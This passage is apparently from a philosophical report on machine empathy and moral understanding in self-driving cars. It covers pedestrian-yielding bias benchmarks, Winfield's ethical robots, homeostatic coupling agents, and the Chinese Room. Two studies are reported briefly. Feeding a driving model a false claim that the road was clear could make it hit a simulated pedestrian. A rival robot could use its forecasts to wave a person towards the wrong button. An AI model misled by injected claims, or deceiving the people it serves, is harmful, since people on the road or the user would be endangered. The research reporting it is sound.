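Disability had the most consistent effect in the text test, where all four models stopped least readily for people described as paralysed. Other biases varied in direction between models. Qwen-3, for example, stopped less often for women than for men, while Mistral and Qwen-3-VL stopped slightly more often for women. Only Qwen-2.5-VL's preference for lighter skin clearly resembled the bias of American drivers, and SPHINX tended to favour darker skin. Yoldas and colleagues also found significant age bias, but they give the rates for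 each age group only in their online data.

With more than 3,000 scenes, a gap of one percentage point can be statistically significant, as it was between Mistral's rates for women and men, but Qwen-3's 10% rate for paralysed people matters far more. The cause may be the wording of the description rather than hostility towards disabled people in the training text. In the description, someone starts to cross the road and is then called paralysed, so a model might conclude that the person cannot be moving. For a wheelchair user with paralysed legs, that conclusion would be as dangerous as hostility.

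The image test is weaker evidence, as its designers acknowledge. The model itself assigned people to the groups, sometimes wrongly, and the groups may appear in different kinds of street. If a model mostly labels people as Indian in crowded, slow traffic, the traffic could explain the higher stopping rate.

These models answered questions about descriptions or still images rather than driving a car. They gave one-word answers without reasoning first, much like the models that answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas. All except GPT-4o were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their developers had not trained them specifically to drive. A deployed car would combine many images and might have a separate program that brakes for anyone in its path. The benchmark can reveal a bias that a developer should look for in the finished car, but not how often that car would fail to yield.

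A car might also never represent a pedestrian's religion or ethnicity. However, the researchers found that personal characteristics could enter through a model's descriptions of images. When they asked a model to describe the original photographs without asking for gender, 258 of the 3,346 descriptions included it.

They suggest filtering such details out before a model decides, which would work well for religion and ethnicity. Age and disability are harder, because a careful driver needs to know that the person ahead is a small child or is crossing slowly with a stick. German traffic law requires extra care for these people. A filter could pass on "may move suddenly" or "needs more time" and leave out the person's age or diagnosis, but somebody would have to check that these descriptions were accurate.

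### Whether uneven yielding counts against understanding

Human drivers also yield to some pedestrians more than others but, as with passing a stopped school bus, this is weak evidence that they don't understand why they should stop. A driver who passes a black pedestrian and stops for the next white one may sincerely believe that race is irrelevant. If he is shown a recording, he may recognise that he did wrong and try to change.

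But we credit people with understanding despite their inconsistency because we have other evidence of it. They can explain why race is irrelevant and apply the reason to a case nobody has mentioned, such as a pedestrian's accent. For a language-model driver, that evidence would be its explanations, which in the driving models tested so far have only a weak or unreliable connection to the car's path. If consistent behaviour is the main remaining evidence, inconsistency seriously weakens the case that the model understands. Whether a model's internal structure could supply better evidence is a separate question.

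Some inconsistencies also matter more than others. Mistral's one-point gap between women and men is compatible with almost any view of what the model understands. Qwen-3's result for paralysed people is more serious because it conflicts with the purpose of yielding. Cars stop because a pedestrian can be badly hurt and may not be able to get out of the way. Both reasons apply more strongly to someone who can't move quickly, yet Qwen-3's answers were less protective of paralysed people, which goes beyond ignoring those reasons as a prejudiced driver might.

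The image models' low stopping rates may be more revealing than the differences between groups. LLaVA-NeXT's typical rate was 1%, even though the test included only images for which it had already answered that the person intended to cross and that the car had to stop for them to cross safely. These answers are not strictly contradictory, since the car may have the right of way, but a driver who knew that someone was about to step out would stop anyway.

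Equal treatment would not show understanding either. A program that always answered "stop" would have no bias, and Llama-3.1 came close to doing this on most of the text scenes. A more informative test would correct the model on one group and then test it on another. For example, an engineer could explain that a pedestrian's religion has nothing to do with whether a car should stop. If the model then also no longer treated people differently by skin colour, but still allowed more time for someone on crutches, it would at least be applying the reason to new cases.

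## Which parts of empathy a machine could have

People often give way to someone on crutches without thinking about why. They can tell that the person is struggling, they may feel some of the strain themselves, and they want the person to cross safely. "Empathy" covers all three, but a machine might have one without the others.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) describes three components of empathy that researchers commonly distinguish. Cognitive empathy is working out how someone else perceives their situation. A driver uses it when she sees a boy watching his ball roll across the road and realises that he hasn't noticed her car. Affective empathy is sharing what someone else feels, as when a driver sees a lorry pass too close to a cyclist and flinches along with the cyclist. Empathic concern is being moved to help. A driver has it if he waits for an older man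 to finish crossing after the lights change because he wants the man to be safe, even if he doesn't share the man's anxiety.

Cognitive empathy alone does not make a driver protective, since a driver who reads people well can use that skill to push into a queue in front of whoever looks most timid. Protective driving does need some cognitive empathy, because the driver has to judge whether a child has seen the car, and a child who hasn't is more likely to step out. It also needs something that functions like empathic concern, by making the child's safety a reason to slow down. The case for affective empathy is weaker, because a driver who fully shared a cyclist's fright might drive worse for the next minute.

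### Detecting distress, displaying sympathy and caring

Machines can already do some things that look like empathy. *The compassion illusion* describes software that estimates people's emotions from facial expressions, stress in their voices and changes in heart rate, and chatbots such as Replika and Woebot that reply with comforting words. Tagesson and Stenseke cite a study in which healthcare professionals found an AI's answers to medical questions almost ten times as empathetic as physicians' answers. But the professionals were judging written text, so the study does not show that the AI would do anything for a patient.

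The Waymo car that stopped on a teenager's foot in Scottsdale illustrates the difference between detecting distress and acting on it. A microphone and a sound classifier might have detected his screams, and a loudspeaker could have played an apology, but he would still have been trapped. To help him, the software would have had to treat his pain as a reason to consider moving.

One way to test whether a machine is organised around an outcome is to see what it does when its first response fails. A car organised around the boy's safety would check whether his foot was free and, if it wasn't, try something else, such as asking him which way to move, whereas a car that only displayed sympathy would stop after playing the apology. Passing this test would show that the car's response was directed at helping the boy, but not that the car felt anything.

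### A robot that simulates someone else's danger

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that made such an effort but displayed nothing. They used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena 220 cm by 180 cm, with a virtual "hole" 60 cm square. Robot A had to reach a goal on the far side without entering the hole. Robot H, which stood in for a person, started out heading straight for the hole. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole.

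A tracking system gave robot A the position and heading of both robots. Twice a second, A's software simulated what would happen to each robot over the next ten seconds if A took a particular action. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could cover 300 seconds of movement, enough to try about 30 actions. The software then scored the danger to each robot and chose an action.

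Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with four possible actions, where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses whatever is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, although it could have stayed perfectly safe by standing still.

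Taken literally, this rule gives the person absolute priority, so the robot would drive into the hole just to reduce the danger to her from 10 to 9. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the laboratory software as less extreme. It scored each action with a weighted sum of several things, including how close the action took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot and whether it left a "human" in danger. A self-driving car's planner uses the same kind of arithmetic when it computes other people's risk.

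When A had one robot to save, it succeeded in every run. It drove into H's path, and H's collision avoidance turned H away from the hole. A then went on to its goal.

The researchers then added another stand-in for a person, H2. Both stand-ins began at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. In Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, a blog post on the experiment, the results of 33 runs were:

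| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

A had time to save one of them, but it sometimes started towards H, detected that H2 was also in danger, turned towards H2, and reached neither in time. Its software recalculated the best action every half-second and kept no record of which robot it had set out to save. When A did save one, it had usually detected one danger before the other because of small differences in the robots' starting positions and timing.

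Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule. This is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person, but a weaker reason not to program a coin toss, which treats both people alike. A robot that tossed once and kept to the result should have been able to save one of them each time. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that the robots in one of Isaac Asimov's later novels settle ties this way.

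### What the simulation shares with perspective-taking

Winfield and colleagues say the simulator arguably gives the robot "a very simple artificial theory of mind", meaning an ability to work out what someone else thinks or intends. The comparison has some merit because the robot uses the same simulator to predict what will happen to itself and to H, and the prediction changes what it does.

But the simulation doesn't represent what H knows or wants. It forecasts H's movements, which is one thing cognitive empathy does, by assuming that H will continue in a straight line at its current speed. A person watching would understand that H is in danger because it cannot detect the hole. If the researchers gave H a sensor that detected the hole, the person would expect H to stop by itself, but Robot A would still set off to intercept H until H slowed or turned.

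A later robot came slightly closer to responding to what a person wants. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a robot assistant uses the movements of a "human", again played by another robot, to predict which of two response buttons she is heading for. If it is the wrong one, the assistant waves its arms to point out the right one. The researchers told the assistant which button was right.

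A rival robot, designed to win the reward for itself, could use the same forecasts to wave her towards the wrong button. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) explains that which actions are appropriate depends on whether the evaluation is meant to keep the robot safe or to make it behave ethically. The robot gives the person priority because people wrote the evaluation to score actions that way.

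In the blog post, Winfield described the robot's hesitation by saying that it "changes its mind". When a reader objected, he agreed that the robot had no mind to make up and that he had used too much "anthropomorphic licence". He said instead that the robot changed its decision.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Robot A lost nothing when H reached the hole. Some neuroscientists think that harm to others can matter to a machine only if the machine has something of its own at stake.

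In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose robots that would regulate themselves in a way similar to homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions inside the body within the limits of survival. They argue that in animals with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help guide behaviour, and that such robots might acquire an equivalent of feeling. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot of this kind could have soft skin with electronic sensors, so that it could detect a cut and start a repair, and would then have a reason of its own to avoid damage.

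A machine that cared only about its own survival could be dangerous to people, so Man and Damasio add a link between its feelings and those of others. They summarise the design in two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They think that if a robot were already capable of genuine feeling, making this link unbreakable would make it behave ethically. The main difficulty is that they do not show that self-repair produces feeling, and even the friendly article in Science News calls the conclusion "just a bit optimistic".

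In 2023, Man, Damasio and eight colleagues argued that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising and performing emotion, leaves out feeling, and so encourages sociopathic behaviour. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths can learn to recognise other people's emotions and respond in the expected way, but this hardly stops them doing harm, because they don't share the feelings.

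The comparison with sociopaths is a fair warning about chatbots that have only learned to sound kind, but it is less convincing for cars. A sociopath harms people while pursuing his own aims, such as money or power, and lacks a feeling that would hold other people back. A car has no such aims unless its designers supply them. They do supply some, such as getting the passenger there quickly, but they can also give pedestrians' safety a higher priority, whereas nobody can set a sociopath's priorities for him.

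### Experiments with coupled agents

Parts of the proposal now exist in simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained software agents to maintain their own energy. In the simplest test, one agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a Partner that has no other source of food. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step unless the agent eats.

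The Possessor tries to reduce a quantity called drive, D, which measures need. It is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when energy is low. In some versions, the researchers coupled the Partner's need to the Possessor's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. Looking only one step ahead, these are the expected values, and lower is better:

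| Action | Possessor's need | Partner's need | D without coupling | D with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

An uncoupled agent eats, because passing the food leaves it with a one-in-ten chance of going hungry. A coupled agent passes the food.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions in training. Agents that ignored the Partner rarely shared, and letting them observe the Partner's energy made no difference. Agents with coupling shared, but those that couldn't observe the Partner's energy handed out food indiscriminately. Agents with both passed food more selectively, when the Partner needed it. The same pattern held when the agent had to fetch the food and carry it along a row of five positions.

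The researchers also removed the agents' direct access to each other's energy and gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its expression, then applied this to the Partner's expression. In the five-position test, pairs in which the Possessor only observed the Partner lasted about 350 steps. Pairs with coupling lasted about 2,150 steps, and pairs with both coupling and observation lasted between 2,600 and 2,800. The method worked because the two agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way. A car has no face or body like a child's, so it could not learn what a frightened child looks like by studying itself and would have to learn from recordings of children.

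It is not very surprising that observation alone failed. An agent that gains nothing from its Partner's survival has no reason to give food away, however much it knows, and Yoshida and Man's analysis predicted that eating would always be its best choice. The coupling formula adds someone else's need, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own. Some planners have done the same for years by applying a social weight to a pedestrian's risk, so if the formula counts as affective empathy, they have it too. The experiment seems rather to show how a priority, described in the language of feeling, changes behaviour.

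Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tries to separate the two ideas in a smaller model whose every step can be inspected. The agent chooses based only on its own predicted internal state, with no term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress enters earlier, by disturbing that state. In a test with one item of food, the agent switched from eating to sharing when the partner's distress counted for about 91% as much as its own. Sharing lowered the agent's final energy from 0.79 to 0.54 and raised the partner's from 0.19 to 0.44. The sharing stopped when Sanyal cut the link between the partner's distress and the agent's state, or fed that link false information about the partner.

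Coupling did not guarantee a rescue, however. In a longer test, the agent had to carry food down a corridor. With higher energy costs and a change in how much energy food provided, no strength of coupling saved the partner in time. Similarly, a driver who cares a great deal about a child can still be going too fast to stop.

Sanyal says none of this is evidence of empathy or consciousness. He also acknowledges that designers can make an agent help by adding another agent's welfare to its reward. The internal route shows that a self-directed agent can be built to help, but it does not show that helping requires this design.

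These agents all ran in very simple simulated worlds, and their "distress" was a number. *Artificial consciousness* describes an architecture by Asada for artificial pain, which simulates the nervous system's response to pain. It also includes a version of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to one's own actions and to other people's, so that a robot could develop a kind of emotional contagion. Damasio has received a US patent for his idea of artificial vulnerability, but Crable writes that AI with a built-in sense of vulnerability may be some way off. A soft-bodied robot that protects people because it feels their danger is still a proposal.

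In Yoshida and Man's formula, the agent's own need counts for twice as much as its partner's. A car with that weighting might protect itself at a pedestrian's expense, even though a dented wing matters far less than a broken leg. Engineers could give the pedestrian's need more weight, but designers of ordinary planners already face that choice, and here the weight would also have to overcome the car's self-interest. If the car could feel, its suffering would matter too. *Artificial consciousness* reports that, for this reason, some researchers want a moratorium on work towards artificial consciousness until 2050.

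### Whether protection needs shared feeling

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2022 that empathic AI in healthcare faces in-principle obstacles that better engineering cannot remove. On Tagesson and Stenseke's summary, AI has no lived experience of its own, so it cannot share a patient's. *Why care resists coding* similarly argues that a simulation can reproduce the outward signs of empathy but lacks the sensitivity to vulnerability and the accountability that good care requires.

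Anat Perry's 2023 objection concerns what empathy means to the person who receives it. People like an AI's sympathetic messages until they learn that an AI wrote them. Perry thinks this is partly because they then know that nobody shares their pain. Human empathy also takes time and effort, so offering it shows that the other person matters, whereas an AI can offer the same words to everyone without either.

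Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes. A parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child doubts it is real. They also expect attitudes to change as AI systems become more sophisticated and more attached to particular people. But this doesn't answer Montemayor and colleagues, because an AI that convinced everybody it shared their feelings might still have none. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that AI may be unable to share feelings.

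Both objections matter most where being understood is part of what a person needs, as it is for a patient with bad news. The child by the van needs the car to slow down. She benefits whether or not she knows about it, and the car's lack of emotional effort doesn't make her any less safe. Empathic concern doesn't always depend on shared feeling in people, either. *Tool or Companion?* describes it as a motivation to help that can follow from sharing someone's emotions, understanding them, or both. A paramedic can work out that a patient is in pain and do everything possible to relieve it while feeling calm.

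A machine may not have empathic concern in the full sense, since being moved to help may require feeling. But its designers can give it a standing priority to help others, which leads to much of the same behavior on the road. Winfield's robot had such a priority, and it saved H in every run where H was the only robot to save.

The better argument for feeling concerns situations nobody planned for. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, says a system flexible enough to do things its makers didn't anticipate will also do harm they didn't anticipate. People who share someone's pain have a reason to stop causing it even if no rule covers the case. In Scottsdale, where the usual rule kept the car on the boy's foot, a car with only a list of rules would have had no such reason.

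This shows that a car needs a broad aim as well as specific rules, but not that the aim must come from feeling. An instruction to minimise injury to anyone nearby would also cover the trapped foot, provided the car could detect that the foot was trapped and that moving would help. The difficulty would be recognising an unfamiliar injury, which a car would also have to do before it could feel pain at that injury.

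Another option is to leave the empathy to people. *Heartless Rulez!* discusses having a human supervise AI to fill its "empathy gap". It warns that people may then blame the machine for their own decisions, and that in some medical tests a human and an AI together may have done worse than the AI alone. Waymo already has human agents who can help its cars, but their empathy is little help if the software's only question to them is about a school bus's lights, as happened in Austin.

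### Bloom's argument that empathy is a poor guide

The psychologist Paul Bloom doubts that affective empathy is a good basis for moral decisions even in people. In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, he compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel more for those who are attractive, similar to them or close to them, and one identifiable child can move them more than a large number of victims. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means wanting others to do well and reasoning about how to help them, without taking on their feelings.

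A driver who feels for a child waiting at the kerb may stop suddenly and wave her across without thinking of the motorcyclist coming up in the next lane. When a fleet passes cyclists too closely, the risk is spread over thousands of streets, so there is no single person to empathise with. If drivers empathise more with people similar to themselves, they could also be less considerate to some pedestrians than to others, though the research in Portland did not establish why drivers stopped less often for black pedestrians.

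Defenders of empathy answer that people can direct it. Tagesson and Stenseke cite an experiment in which people who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug a member of another group. They also cite researchers who recommend regulating empathy's components separately, for example by relying on perspective-taking when sharing another person's feelings would be biased or exhausting. On this view, partiality is a fault in how people use empathy, and giving up empathy because of it would be an overreaction.

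Empathy may also help people notice unfairness. A traffic engineer who has never thought about crossing a road with a walking frame may time the green light for a brisk adult. The same timing for everyone would be impartial, but it would leave slower people stranded halfway. Moor similarly conceded that a robot without empathy might overlook what people need. Bloom could reply that imagining someone's situation is cognitive empathy, which his argument does not reject. The disagreement would then be mainly about whether people would bother to imagine crossing with a walking frame if they never felt anything for those who use one.

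According to *In praise of empathic AI*, people tire of empathy and tend to avoid it with strangers and members of other groups, whereas AI seems to express it reliably and impartially in conversation. AI's decisions can still be uneven. In Yoldas and colleagues' test, language models gave way least readily to people described as paralysed, although nothing suggests that the models felt less for them.

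Like human empathy, artificial affective empathy could favor some people over others. A car that had it could share the distress only of people it had detected and whose expressions it could read. If its software read adults' faces better than children's, or missed the signs of fear in some disabled people, its empathy would protect those groups less. A planner that gives a child's safety the same weight whether or not her face is visible would avoid that bias, though it would still have to detect her.

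## Arguments that a program cannot understand a value, and the replies

Planning software can give a child priority without feeling anything for her. Several philosophers go further and argue that no program could understand why she should have priority, however well the car drives. The best known of their arguments dates from 1980. Each argument applies better to some kinds of driving software than to others.

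### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside push questions in Chinese through a slot. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes that the rulebook prescribes, and pushes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle's argument runs:

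1. A computer running a program does what the man does, which is to handle symbols by their shape according to rules.
2. The man can follow the rules perfectly without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The man in the room could do the calculations of the planner from the van example by hand. He gets slips of numbers, including a 4, which is the engineers' code for a child. He follows the rulebook, multiplying some numbers, adding others, and handing back the slip with the lowest total. The totals are 0.12, 0.05 and 0.16, so he hands back the slip for 0.05. The car outside slows to 15 mph, but the man does not know that there is a child, a car or a street.

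The systems reply is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and stored notes. The man is only one component, like a processor chip. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply deny that this follows. If someone asks the man in English what he has just written, he can't say, but if they ask in Chinese, he gives a sensible answer. We would expect this if his head now contained two systems that shared no knowledge.

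Searle also relies on our feeling that nothing in the room understands, and this feeling may be unreliable for large programs. A network with ten billion parameters needs roughly 20 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word, which would take a man doing one per second more than 600 years. Nobody has a reliable sense of what such a process as a whole could understand.

A hand-written cost function is different because one person can read all of it. The whole system can understand only if something in it could amount to understanding, and the formula contains a weight for children but no reason for that weight. We could count the engineers who chose the weight as part of the system. They do understand, but then we would be crediting the car with its designers' understanding.

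Another answer, the robot reply, is that the man's symbols lack meaning because he is shut in a room. If the computer had cameras and wheels, as a self-driving car does, its symbols would connect with things in the world. Searle thought that cameras would only bring the man more slips of symbols he didn't understand. Some of his output might turn a steering wheel, but he wouldn't know that it did.

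Cameras and wheels give a reason to say that the code 4 is about children, whatever the man knows, because in a working car the code appears when a child does and makes the car slow down near her. They help much less with explaining why children matter, because sensors such as lidar can measure how far away a child is, but none can detect what is wrong with hitting her.

A language model can explain why someone pushing a bicycle might cross away from a crosswalk. The Uber car in Tempe had more direct contact with the world, yet its software made no allowance for this. This suggests that lack of such contact isn't the main obstacle to understanding pedestrians. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* describes a dilemma for theories that tie understanding to a living body: either language models can make sense of things without one, or their skill with language doesn't require that kind of sense-making.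 Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, doubts that even a body would be enough.

### Whether the label "child" is about children

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, and none leads to the things the symbols stand for. He called this the symbol-grounding problem. Applied to a car, the argument is:

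1. A symbol means something to a system only if the system itself can connect the symbol with the things it stands for.
2. The label "child" in a car's software owes its connection with children to the people who chose the word and labelled the training pictures.
3. So the label means "child" to the engineers and nothing to the car.

The best reply is that the car's driving does not depend on the English word "child". If the engineers changed the label to "category 4" throughout the software, the car would drive exactly as before. On the street, the detector connects the label with children when no engineer is present. People taught it to do so, but people also teach toddlers the word "dog" by pointing at dogs.

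It is less clear what the label stands for. If nearly all the children in the training pictures are small upright figures, the label might stand for children or for small upright figures. A child-sized crash-test dummy would trigger it, and a child lying in the road might not. We would call both mistakes, but they are errors in how the car applies the label only if the label is supposed to stand for children.

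*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think training can supply this "supposed to" in language models. Training is a form of selection, so an internal state that survives because it tracks something acquires the function of tracking it, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. If the state then responds to something else, it has made an error. The same could be true of a trained detector, but only if its training separated children from small upright figures. If every child in the pictures was a small upright figure, training favoured detecting children and detecting small upright figures equally, and nothing in the detector's history makes its response to the dummy a mistake.

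A system can also label children correctly and still have a poor concept of a child. Someone who knows what a child is knows that children are hard to see behind cars, run without looking and can't be blamed for ignoring traffic rules. Philosophers who follow Robert Brandom think that having a concept means mastering such connections, including what would justify calling someone a child and what would follow from it. Ryan Simonelli uses this account to argue that a language model could understand what it says without being sentient, since it can learn the connections from text. His argument doesn't show that a planner understands what a child is if the planner uses the label only to look up a weight of 1.5, because that is a single connection.

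A detector responds to actual children, but its label supports very few inferences. A language model can list the consequences of being a child at length, but it cannot perceive one without cameras. Language-model drivers combine the two abilities, but in tests of Alpamayo 1.5 and similar models, the text a model produced about the scene had limited influence on the path it planned. This suggests that the two abilities are weakly connected.

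*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* objects that language models only simulate assertion, and that sophisticated behaviour alone can't establish that they take part in giving and asking for reasons. A driver who says he slowed for a child vouches for the statement, and others can hold him to it. If a car's explanation is false, someone at the manufacturer has to answer for it. This is a good reason not to treat the explanation as testimony, but a weaker reason to deny that the model has the concept of a child, because someone can grasp a concept without being in a position to vouch for anything.

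### Values in a machine that feels nothing

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that act exactly as moral people do but have no experiences. They give to charity and protect the vulnerable, and they feel no sympathy or guilt. She thinks that algorithms already resemble them in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither can be moral agents:

1. To act for moral reasons, one must understand what it means to harm someone.
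2. To understand that, one must have some experience of pleasure and pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz writes that for an AI without feeling, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a number for its weight. This accurately describes a cost function with a social weight for pedestrians. She also rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents, because she thinks nothing without feeling could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

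One of Véliz's examples resembles the accident in Scottsdale, where a Waymo car stopped on a teenager's foot. In her example, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Even if the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. By the same argument, a car that had rolled off the teenager's foot when he screamed would only have carried out an instruction.

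Semler (2025) replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that the premise about experience requires too much. We can know a great deal about pain from the outside, including that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. We use this knowledge when we consider someone else's pain, because we don't feel it ourselves. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally, and people can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

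Véliz does not require people to have felt every kind of pain. A woman who has never given birth can sympathise with one who is in labour, because she has felt other pain. Everyone in Semler's examples has some such experience to draw on, so the examples don't show that a being with none could understand harm. Semler accepts this, and also that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness. But she asks why a small amount of experience should make such a difference. A person who has felt only ordinary sadness does not know from it what depression is like, so if she understands why depression matters, most of that understanding must come from elsewhere.

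Semler's argument is more convincing than Véliz's when applied to traffic. Few drivers have been hit by a car, and what they know about it comes mainly from other people. Pain also isn't the main reason to avoid hitting a child. A collision that killed her instantly might not hurt at all, but it would still be terrible because she would lose the rest of her life. Véliz could say that only a being that values its own life can grasp what such a loss means, but this is different from claiming that the being must have felt pain, and she would need a separate argument for it.

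Véliz also argues that instructions can only be proxies for moral reasons. If a programmer told a robot not to make people cry, it would refuse to let anyone vaccinate a child. Adding an exception for vaccination wouldn't cover the next case nobody had thought of. This is a serious problem for hand-written rules, as Waymo found when an instruction to keep out of the way of buses led its cars to drive past children. Semler replies that the problem comes from how engineers program machines, not from the machines' lack of consciousness. A trained network doesn't have to follow written rules, though it can learn a bad proxy, such as using the car's recent speed to decide what to do next.

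Véliz argues that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, because people can only program it. This is true of a cost function. Words can change what a language-model driver does, but so far this looks little like persuasion. Falsely telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear could make it hit a simulated pedestrian. A driver open to reasons would have looked at the pedestrian and rejected the statement.

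Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, go further than Semler and argue that a machine without sentience could in principle be a person. They use the philosopher John Rawls's account, in which a person has a sense of justice and a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life), and argue that neither capacity requires feeling. They have in mind language models with memory, planning and tools, but think that no current system has either capacity. Both capacities have to last, since Rawls attributes them to people over a complete life. A car's priority for pedestrians lasts only until the company sends out new software, which is one reason to regard the priority as the company's.

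### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument in 2015 that was aimed at autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises it and concludes that it is unsound. In outline, it is:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death should act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons.
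3. So people should not leave such matters to a machine, even if its decisions are as good as theirs.

Suppose a soldier kills only legitimate targets but does it out of racial hatred. Most people would object to sending him into battle. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think a similar objection applies to sending a machine, though they allow that other considerations, such as a large reduction in mistakes, could outweigh it.

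A self-driving car brakes for a child because its software gives braking the best overall score, which is not the reason braking is right. On this argument, there is something wrong with letting the car make the choice even if the child is as safe as she would have been with a human driver.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers also fall short of the ideal, so a machine that can't act for a wrong reason may be morally preferable to people who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The reply is even stronger for driving, because nobody screens drivers for their motives, and some stop for a pedestrian only because they have noticed a police car. A planner with no information about race cannot drive past someone out of racial contempt, although a network trained on recordings of prejudiced drivers could reproduce their behavior.

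Reasons matter more when we decide whether to praise someone. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that a person deserves moral praise for doing the right thing only if she did it for the reasons that make it right. The driver who stopped because of the police car deserves no praise, but we would still rather have him on the road than a kind man who didn't stop. So the argument is a much better reason to withhold praise from the car than to keep it off the street.

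The right reasons may also belong to the machine's designers. A father who fits a gate at the top of the stairs acts out of care for his daughter, and nobody thinks less of the protection because the gate has no motives. An engineer who gives pedestrians a high weight because they are easily hurt also acts for a good reason. This defence works best when engineers write the cost function by hand. In a network trained on recordings, nobody chose the balance between a child's risk and a passenger's time, so there may be no reason behind it. Such a network reflects its designers' reasons less well, even though it is a better candidate for understanding a value.

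Semler also disputes the claim that machines cannot act for moral reasons. She describes a man, Aleks, who can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. To respond to the moral reason, Aleks must notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and be able to choose differently if the facts change. Semler argues that none of this requires consciousness.

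A planner does something similar when it rejects a quick path because of the risk to someone. But Semler distinguishes responding to reasons from understanding them. Someone could identify the reasons, weigh them and act on them by following a moral rulebook, without understanding why the rules are as they are. She compares this to a moral version of the Chinese Room. Her argument is about a sophisticated robot that engineers might one day build, and she does not claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts. So even on one of the accounts most favourable to machines, a car with a hand-written cost function does not understand the priority it follows.

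Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. Even so, a machine may not need everything that people need, just as it doesn't need sleep to drive safely. The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu takes a middle position, described in the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*. She thinks that transformers, the networks behind language models, have something that works like practical judgement and can take morally relevant facts into account. They could therefore act in line with Kant's ethics, which stresses duty, without being moral agents.

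### What understanding would look like inside a network

Semler's account of understanding is functional, meaning that understanding depends on what a system can do, not on what it is made of or feels. These abilities include explaining a reason in one's own words and applying it to similar cases. A sceptic can object that abilities are not enough. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that gives intelligent answers by looking them up in an enormous table. It would pass any test of conversation, but few people would say it understood anything.

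Beckmann and Queloz respond by looking at how language models produce their answers. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things connect, and they distinguish three levels of it. The driving examples in this table are hypothetical:

| Level | What a model has inside it | What it might be in a driving model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature for the many appearances of the same thing | The same feature responds to a girl on foot, a boy on a scooter and the word "schoolchild" |
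| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts and change with them | The model still represents a child who has walked behind a bus |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that connects many separate facts | One mechanism slows the car wherever a hidden person might step out |

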